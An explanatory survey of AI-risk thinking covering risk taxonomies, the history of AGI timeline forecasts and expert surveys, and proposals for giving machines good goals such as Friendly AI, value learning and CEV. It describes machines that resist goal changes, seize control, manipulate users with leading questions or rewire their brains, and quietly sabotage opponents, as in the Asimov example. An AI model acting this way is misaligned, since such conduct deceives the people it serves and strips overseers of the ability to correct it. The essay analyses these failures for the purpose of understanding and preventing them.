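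In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) spent most of their survey classifying remedies, but they also divided the arguments for the danger into two. In the first, people gradually hand over jobs and decisions until they can no longer replace the machines. In the second, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or more intelligent. In a "hard takeoff", one AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, which leaves little time to correct its goals. A "soft takeoff" leaves more time, but it might also produce many competing AGIs, and those with the least regard for human values could prevail. Sotala and Yampolskiy set a lower threshold for harm than Bostrom did, including any risk that could seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more.

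| Scheme | What it sorts | Is malice needed? | Does misuse by people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers (2002) | Outcomes | No | Yes |
| Philosophical and technical failure (2008) | Causes | No | No |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook (2009) | Kinds of harm, then causes of the worst one | No | Yes, as a separate and brief item |
| Malignant failures (2014) | The machine's behaviour | No | No |
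| Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey (online in December 2014) | Routes by which machines gain power | No | Mentioned, then set aside |

### Happiness in the water supply

If engineers told a powerful machine to make people happy, it might put a drug in the water that kept everyone blissful and idle for life. In Bostrom's version, the machine puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, the case of the drugged population fits the definition of a crunch, since human life continues but develops no further. It is not a bang, because people are still alive. However, Bostrom classed takeovers by machines with faulty goals as shrieks, and this case belongs there if what the machine builds for itself counts as an advanced civilisation. If the drugged population stopped having children, the crunch or shriek would end in extinction within about a century.

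To apply Yudkowsky's scheme, you have to know what the engineers were thinking. If they believed that pleasant feelings are all that matters, the machine worked as they intended and the failure was philosophical. If they wanted people to lead full lives and thought their code measured that, the failure was technical. They may well never have asked themselves what they meant by happiness, as Minsky would have expected, and then the failure is hard to classify.

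The drug is a case of perverse instantiation, one of Bostrom's three malignant failures, if it would have horrified the engineers. The other two are infrastructure profusion, which occurs if the machine covers the farmland with drug factories, and mind crime, which occurs if it tests the doses on conscious simulated patients. But if the engineers were the ones who valued only pleasure, the machine has done what they intended, and none of the three failures describes the blissful population, even though the outcome is no better for everyone else.

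Russell and Norvig would blame the utility function. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey describes a similar case, in which a machine meant to satisfy people's preferences does so by changing their brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. None of the five schemes requires the machine to be hostile to anyone.

The differences matter more if a government orders the drug to keep its citizens quiet. The 2002 scheme classifies this case as before, because the machine does the same thing and the population ends up in the same state. The textbook lists it as AI used for undesirable ends. It is not a philosophical or technical failure, because nobody was trying to build a friendly machine and the code did what its owners wanted. Nor is it a malignant failure of the project, since the project succeeded from the government's point of view.

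### Misuse, crowds of machines and present-day harm

These writers left out misuse because they were answering people who thought good intentions would be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that AGIs might give their owners overwhelming military, economic or political power, but explicitly limited themselves to machines that cause harm even though their owners mean well. This was a reasonable way to isolate a neglected problem, but readers could easily mistake the result for a complete list of what might go wrong.

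The schemes also deal mostly with one machine at a time. In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, rapid automated trading contributed to a collapse, though no single program need have been trying to cause it. It would be hard to find a philosophical or technical failure in any one of the programs. Bostrom's whimpers cover competition between minds over very long periods, and *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds with many powerful machines, though his malignant failures don't include such worlds. Sotala and Yampolskiy said most directly that when there are many machines, making some of them safe is not enough.

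The writers used present-day harms mainly as a warning of worse to come. Besides the flash crash, they mentioned automatic defence systems that had malfunctioned and killed people, and bank software that blocks a customer's credit card because of an unusual purchase. They explained that one group of researchers worked on the ethics of existing systems and another on future AGI, but left out much of the first group's work. Russell and Norvig, however, briefly included jobs and accountability.

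Later classifications restored most of this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems together cause harm and no one of them is at fault. The happiness machine counts as misalignment if it knew its developers would object to the drug, and as a mistake if it didn't. The government's order counts as misuse. However, Shah and colleagues concentrated on misuse and misalignment, and considered only harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole.

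The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost privacy, alongside loss of control. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses past harms as evidence. It lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious damage.

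Neither Shah and colleagues nor Bengio's report includes a heading for mind crime, meaning harm that people or machines might do to conscious programs.

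## When they expected advanced AI to arrive

How urgent these dangers seemed depended on when people expected advanced AI to arrive. Turing had allowed up to a thousand years. From the late 1950s, most people who gave a date put it only a few decades ahead, and some of those dates have now passed.

Good made four forecasts between 1959 and 1970, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superintelligence arriving in the first third of the 21st century. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected it to do so in the 2020s. Yudkowsky's early forecasts go back to 2001, when he still hoped his own institute would build advanced AI, and Ben Garfinkel quotes them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*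 (2022). Kurzweil gave his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave his in a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 20 years ahead, multiplied or divided by 1½ | Judgement |
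| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Judgement; brain size for the cost |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Judgement |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | Judgement |
| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer | About 2028 | Brain size and hardware trends |
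| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or in people aided by them | Between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trends |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware to match the brain | 2020s | Brain size and hardware trends |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Brain size and hardware trends |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people | Between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Judgement about his own project |
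| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test, by passing for a person in typed conversation | 2029 | Hardware trends |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, with machine intelligence a billion times that of all people today | 2045 | Hardware trends |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Judgement, informed by growth in computing power and data |

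These dates refer to different events. Moravec's was for the hardware, which could exist for years before anyone wrote a program that made it think. Good's date of 1978 was for the whole sequence, including the intelligence explosion. Only Legg gave probabilities for several years, which makes it much easier to judge later how far off his forecast was.

### From neurons to dollars

Good's 1962 forecast came with a price. He took the human cerebral cortex to have about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. He put the cost of the machine at 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars. Written out, the figures are:

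10 billion neurons × 100 dendrites = 1,000 billion dendrites

10<sup>8.7</sup> dollars ≈ 500 million dollars

The "± 1.0" means the cost could range from 50 million to 5 billion dollars. The middle figure comes to 5 cents a neuron, or a twentieth of a cent a dendrite. Good did not explain how he priced the parts. He said only that his estimate was so high because of the brain's size, and that it might be too high because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. If each component could do the work of a million neurons, one after another, 10,000 components would do the work of the whole cortex.

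In the 1965 paper, Good instead calculated the cost from the price of each part. At 10 dollars each, 10 billion artificial neurons would cost 100 billion dollars, 200 times his earlier middle figure. He doubted that anybody would provide more than about £100 million, a thousandth of what Keynes had been worth to the world, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

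To get a date from either sum, Good would have needed to know how fast the price was falling and when somebody would be willing to pay it. His dates look like guesses, which is what he called them. He delivered the lecture behind the 1959 paper in December 1958, and 20 years from then is 1978, so the 1962 forecast may just repeat the earlier one. In the lecture he gave reasons for and against an early date. The number of neurons was a reason against, but engineers could select designs intelligently, while evolution had been blind and wasteful. The 20-year estimate was also conditional on success within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

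### Measuring the brain

Moravec turned the comparison with the brain into a method. He began with the retina, at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job of picking out edges and movement. In a chapter posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that a computer would match a retina at about 1,000 MIPS, or 1,000 million instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger:

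1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second

He then extended a chart of computer prices to see when that much power would become cheap.

An error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the predicted date less than one might expect. In *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and estimated 10 trillion operations a second. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got ten times as much. A tenfold increase takes only a little over three doublings of computer power. By his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, computing prices had meanwhile begun to fall faster, and a $1,000 machine would still reach the new target by about 2030.

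Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and counted signals to get a higher one. About 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carrying 100 five-bit signals a second, come to a little over 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, more than a thousand times Moravec's figure. A factor of a thousand is only ten doublings, or 15 years if computers double in power every 18 months. In a later postscript, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, which is less confident than his abstract may suggest.

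In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported that specialists disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain. At an August 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a gap of a thousand would close in 15 years and a gap of 10 billion in about 50. Vinge thought that if the gap was the larger one, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, before it closed, and the singularity might never come.

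Moravec, who believed that AI depended on hardware, argued that it had made so little progress while computers improved so much because research budgets had shrunk as fast as computer prices. AI laboratories used 10-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and ones costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s, so for decades they had the same 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. He thought this also explained his own early mistakes. In the preface to the same book, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalled that he had promised human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years in updates of an article he wrote for the magazine *Analog*, at a time when the computers researchers used were getting weaker.

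The hardware forecasts have held up well. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 does more than 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's target. But a card that fast isn't enough to produce a human-level mind. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and modern AI also has to be trained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4. A machine doing 100 trillion operations a second would take over 6,000 years to do that many.

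### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 of when it would match people. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

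The most popular answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Good's dates of 1978, 1978 and 1994 fit this pattern, at about 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

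They had two reasons to expect poor forecasts. People get better at judging something when they soon find out whether they were right, but nobody had ever seen an AI of this kind arrive. People are also fairly good at predicting steady work, such as the next generation of chips, but bad at predicting new ideas. Hardware trends can therefore be used to forecast AI only if AI needs no new ideas, and many forecasters never argued that this was true.

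Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had identified experts using a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date. The label "expert authority" in that column, given to 62 forecasts, apparently meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. No column in the published data recorded who was an expert. As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared as both experts and non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, was classed as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.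 Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did for a living:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. AGI researchers may know something that the other groups don't, but it is at least as likely that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who choose to work on it. The preference for about twenty years remains after the correction in every group except "others".

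That preference could have arisen because many of the forecasters belonged to a small circle, and people who read one another's estimates tend to give similar ones. Muehlhauser examined an edited set of 65 of the forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed. Contractors working with MIRI had collected the forecasts, and Yudkowsky, one of those futurists, had co-founded MIRI. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collection held just three forecasts, two of them Moravec's, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power.

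Bostrom suggested another reason in his 2014 book, where he called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", close enough to interest people and far enough off for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. This is a reason to give such forecasts less weight, but it doesn't make them false. A 2011 forecast for 15 to 25 years ahead, between 2026 and 2036, may still come true.

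Some of the famous failed predictions are doubtful examples. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Darrach that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep the advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. That context softens his prediction about employment, but his claim about what machines could do by 1980 was still badly wrong.

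Some people at the time were cautious. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually be able to do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines taking over was far in the future and might never come up.

Kurzweil is the only one of these forecasters whose record anyone has checked in detail, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess the predictions, and the volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true. That is respectable for specific claims about technology made ten years ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues thought it surprisingly good. But Kurzweil assessed his own predictions and put the figure at 86%. If he judges his past predictions that generously, there is reason to be somewhat skeptical of his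 confidence about 2029 and 2045.

### Asking people who had not volunteered

Surveys include people who would not have published a forecast on their own. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Although this was near the end of the field's most optimistic period, the largest group, about 42%, said more than 50 years. About 32% said 20 to 50 years and 27% said within 20. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until one in 2005.

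In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on a survey he had conducted with Vincent Müller, who later became one of his critics. They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2014 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The questionnaire went to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. In total, 170 people (31%) replied. The response rate ranged from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek association, and 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied.

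Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and name the years by which they thought the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most cited authors, they were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

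Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow, but few expected the sudden jump that Good and Yudkowsky had described.

In the last question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 18% to "extremely bad", explained in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe, and 13% to "on balance bad". The most cited authors gave 8% and 13%.

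People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and were more worried than the other respondents. The 18% is therefore probably too high for AI researchers in general. People who found the subject silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. Even the 8% is remarkable, though, because it came from the group with the least connection to the people making the argument.

### Why a small chance seemed enough

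Yudkowsky expected AI by 2010, so he could not put off working on its goals. He wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, the same year he made that forecast, because he wanted the theory ready before his programmers needed it. Vinge wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if the events he predicted were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

In the 1970 paper, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the effects "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, fourteen years before his central estimate for the machine's arrival.

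In 1965, Good valued the machine at a million times as much as Keynes and put the project's budget at a thousandth of Keynes's value. The machine would therefore be worth a billion times its cost, so the project's expected value would cover the cost even if its chance of success were one in a billion. Since Good was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, the same calculation could justify spending as much on safeguards.

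If the possible gain is large enough, an expected-value calculation will justify nearly anything, even when the probability is tiny, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a hundred billion. Good's request in 1970 was easier to defend because he wanted only a discussion and an association, and a chance of a few per cent is enough to justify those.

The date when advanced AI arrives also matters less than how long it takes to learn to give machines good goals. Suppose somebody in 2013 thought this would take 27 years. Work that began at once would finish in 2040, and by the survey's median answers there was an even chance that advanced AI would arrive by then. If the work took nine years, the chance of finishing too late would be about 10%, still a far higher risk than anyone would accept for a bridge. A person could expect AI in 2040 and still think that work should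 have started already, unless, as critics who called the worry premature argued, nobody could do useful work so far in advance.

### The dates from late 2026

Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed. Vinge's period runs to 2030, and the dates between 2028 and 2033 that Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom gave are now close.

Legg's estimate has hardly changed. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, though not necessarily as well as the best of them.

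Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has a more demanding standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer".

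Both men have spent their careers building AI, and their company gains when people believe it will succeed. But Legg was giving nearly the same date when DeepMind was a small start-up with nothing to sell. If they are right, the 2040 median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was more than ten years too late, and the futurists who extrapolated from computer prices came closer than most of the researchers who replied. Both forecasts are for dates less than twenty years away, and Legg's can be checked in January 2028.

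## Proposals to give machines good goals

Some people wanted work on machines' goals to begin decades before advanced AI arrived. Their proposals differ mainly in how much they leave the machine to work out. At one extreme, a designer writes rules for the machine to obey. At the other, people build the machine first and then ask it what is right.

### Asimov's laws as a remedy

Asimov invented his three laws partly because he was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. He thought engineers would build safeguards into a robot, just as they put handles on knives. Under the laws, a robot only has to recognise harm, orders and threats to itself, and know which law takes priority.

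He also admitted that the laws were ambiguous enough to keep him supplied with plots. In two of his stories, machines cause trouble without malfunctioning. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually tell a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, not knowing that the area is dangerous to it. The manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's law of self-preservation because the model is expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, that law and the law of obedience balance, so Speedy runs in circles until one of the engineers risks his own life to trigger the first law. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy decide that people will come to harm without them, so they quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them.

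Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that a longer list of rules would not help much. If human psychology contained 245 drives, and ten commandments somehow gave a machine rough copies of the first ten, the machine would still ignore the other 235. He thought such lists persuade us because we imagine giving them to an attentive human student, who would fill the gaps from a psychology we share. He also complained that nobody who proposed a list of great moral principles included a way out in case the principles were wrong.

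### A jury of the dead

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) suggested choosing a set of admirable people who have died and telling the machine: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The machine would infer their views from their biographies. Davis specified dead people because Bostrom would otherwise object that the machine could manipulate their opinions.

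Davis offered this only as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us. Bostrom had argued that a programmer must ultimately define moral terms in machine operations and memory addresses, which makes the task look nearly hopeless. Davis replied that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. He considered ethics, as people understand it today, one of the easier problems in AI. A machine needs to understand it to follow a story, and certainly to manipulate people as skilfully as Bostrom feared. Davis found it hard to see what technical difficulty would remain in getting such a machine to follow the morality it understood.

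The obvious answer to that last step is that a machine could know what people want and not care, like Bensinger's genie. MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015), names in its title the distinction that Davis had passed over. Davis has since turned out to be right about machines' understanding. A language model can now say fairly sensibly what Abraham Lincoln would have thought of a plan, which by Davis's own account was completely impossible in 2014.

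The moral views of the dead are also dated. Davis said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided moral questions for itself, which might conclude, like the king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are vermin. A jury from 1700 would have seriously disapproved of much that we now value, including much of today's religious freedom. But because Davis's rule only forbids actions, a machine that followed it would refuse to help with such things but would not try to abolish them. This makes it much safer than Russell and Norvig's imaginary machine of 1800, which fights to restore slavery.

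### Goals as guesses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted a machine that could discover its programmers' moral mistakes. He began with a problem that Omohundro and Bostrom later described: an ordinary goal-seeking machine protects its goals from change. A machine with three goals would stop its programmers from deleting one, because its future self would no longer pursue that goal.

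His solution was "external reference semantics", in which the machine treats its stated goals as evidence about the right goals. It distinguishes "Friendliness", its actual aim, from its current description of Friendliness, much as a person distinguishes a city from a map of it. If the machine aimed at whatever its description contained, it could rewrite the description as something easy to achieve. If it took the description as correct by definition, it would defend every error in it. A machine that regards its description as a guess has a reason to let people improve the description.

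Yudkowsky worked through an example. The machine thinks there is a 90% chance that a certain action is Friendly, and it has a view of how programmers tend to react. In 100,000 imaginary cases it expects:

| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance it is Friendly, given the reaction | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

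A single remark from the programmers is nearly enough to decide whether the machine judges something good or bad, however confident it was before. Their silence is slight evidence that the thing is good, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad. The machine also has a reason to keep its programmers able to speak. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the machine's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. Blocking the programmers would remove the machine's best means of improving those odds.

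Yudkowsky pointed out that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because the machine may end up valuing the signals that change the probabilities. He illustrated this with a programmer who tells a machine to love its mother and father. The first version decides to turn the universe into copies of him and ignores his protests. The second concludes that its real goal is his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain. The third understands that his words matter only because a sane person's intentions caused them. It accepts the correction, but it has already converted the Midwest. The fourth asks before acting, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does little harm.

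The third version uses what Yudkowsky called "causal validity semantics". It examines how it got its goals and discounts any with a faulty cause, such as a typing error, a lie or a prejudice the programmer never noticed. In principle, it could even find a mistake in the design of its goal system.

This requires the machine to judge its makers, though at first it must rely mostly on what they tell it, including that they are reliable. If it later learns enough about human nature to estimate a 0.2% chance that they badly overrate themselves, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8%. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be worse, because they might also have tampered with whatever it uses to detect lies. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to exaggerate their certainty. He also hoped that a well-designed machine would reach much the same morality whoever built it.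 That is a very large assumption, even though he argued that human moral reasoning contains many factual beliefs that a machine could check.

The goals also had to survive while the machine rewrote itself. If a machine makes 1,000 revisions to its code and each has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all, and a later version would have no reason to restore what an earlier one lost. A machine that understands this risk will revise its code carefully. In a later paper, Hibbard cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2009 finding that agents able to modify their own code would not choose to change their utility function in any way that conflicted with the current one. That protects a bad goal as well as a good one, so Yudkowsky needed a goal that was both stable and open to correction. He described such a goal, but not in enough detail for anyone to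 build it.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the plan made a fundamental error by leaving politics out of making AI safe. Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be unworkable. But even a perfect design would not make AI safe in projects that chose not to use it.

Yudkowsky soon disowned the 2001 design. On his home page, he advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He later called *Creating Friendly AI* obsolete and said that nothing in it represented his current thinking unless he explicitly said it did. He believed that his 2004 proposal, his blog posts or a good AI textbook had replaced whatever was useful in it. This judgment seems too harsh on the idea of goals as guesses, which others later worked out more carefully.

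### Could anyone prove it?

The first pages of *Creating Friendly AI* include an endorsement from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. By 2010 he was one of the institute's main critics. In an essay on the IEET site, he doubted that anybody could prove a powerful machine Friendly. Such a proof would depend on physics, which scientists sometimes revise. It would also need an exact statement of the goal, and he thought human values were too vague and changeable for that. He also suspected that any very intelligent machine with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it would take far too much computation to run. His paper *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* adds that a proof would probably need major advances in several branches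 of mathematics.

Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. Muehlhauser replied for MIRI in 2013 that proofs can increase confidence in a system but never guarantee that it is safe, which concedes the point about physics. Goertzel's point about stating the goal is more serious, because a flawless proof that a machine will pursue the wrong goal makes matters worse. His own plan assumes that a toddler's good behaviour is evidence of how the adult will behave, an assumption that the treacherous turn puts in doubt.

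### A sandwich and two addresses

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea of goals as guesses a formula. A machine that maximises a reward signal has a motive to seize control of the signal, while a machine with a fixed utility function needs somebody to write the function correctly. Dewey's machine considers many possible utility functions and learns which is likely to be right:

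value(action) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | action) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the machine does and observes, and *U* is a possible utility function. To value an action, the machine works out how likely each history is if it takes that action, how good that history would be according to each utility function, and how likely each function is to be the right one given that history. It then takes the action with the highest value.

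A post called *value learners and wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that is bringing you a sandwich and doesn't know whether you want it at work or at home. Suppose it thinks the chances are 60% and 40%, a sandwich in the right place is worth 10 points and one in the wrong place nothing, and phoning you costs 1 point:

fly to work: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

fly home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

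phone, then deliver: 10 − 1 = 9

So the machine phones you, although nobody told it to. But if it were already 95% sure that you wanted the sandwich at work, it would fly straight there without phoning, because that would be worth 9.5 points, more than phoning first. A value learner defers to people only while it expects to learn something from them, which is fine if its confidence is justified.

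The right utility function also has to be among those the machine considers. A drone that considers only your work and your home will choose one of them even if you tell it you are at your sister's house. The formula does not specify where P(U | h) comes from, so designers have to decide what counts as evidence about values. A mistake there can be as bad as a mistake in the goal.

Suppose a headwind makes delivery to your workplace worth only 8 points, and the drone knows a leading question that will get you to answer "home". If its designers made your answer determine which destination is right, the leading question is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and an honest one 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 7.8, so the drone manipulates you. If your answer only counts as evidence of a wish you already had, the drone learns nothing from the leading question. It would then do best to fly to work, for 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8,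 which is less than 7.8, so it asks honestly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some kinds of agent have this incentive to manipulate, and designed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Researchers have since worked on details the formula left unspecified. Soares listed open problems in learning values from labelled examples in *The Value Learning Problem*. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this method in their dispute over smiling faces. The formula also needs a utility for every history, but some of a machine's hypotheses may predict only the first part of a history. Wyeth and Hutter discuss whether to treat the missing part as a chance that the agent dies in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

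Bostrom discussed value learning in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 21* describes an alternative by the researcher Paul Christiano, an "approval-directed" agent that has no goal of its own and takes whichever action its user would rate most highly after careful thought. The agent must predict one person's judgement well, and it inherits that person's mistakes.

### What humanity would want

The designers of a value learner must still decide whose values it should learn, and whether it should learn the ones people have now or better ones. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer was humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

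CEV extends this to everybody and to harder questions. Yudkowsky defined it in a few lines that he called poetic, and then explained each clause:

| Clause | What the machine has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What you would choose if you had the facts right |
| "Thought faster" | What you would choose after longer or cleverer thought |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What you would choose without traits you want to lose. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he did not hate, the murder is not part of his volition |
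| "Had grown up farther together" | How your views would develop among other people instead of alone in a padded cell |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | Whether the future is predictable enough to act on. If it depends on decisions people have not made yet, the machine leaves their options open |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Whether different people's wishes reinforce one another |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of your desires you would want it to take into account |
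| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want it to rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal counts everyone alive, then about six billion people, and gives the programmers no extra weight. He defended this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither he nor they would want the other side to write in its own morality, so each would advise the other to include the whole world. Living people could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. The argument assumes that the programmers are cautious and willing to be fair, so it does not cover anyone who simply wants to own the world.

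When people's wishes conflict, the machine considers how strong and settled those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about, and a broad change requires less than a very specific one. If people's wishes are too chaotic to yield an answer, the machine is supposed to shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules within two days and left both versions in the paper. He feared that requiring compromise from the start would make it too hard for people to agree on better rules later.

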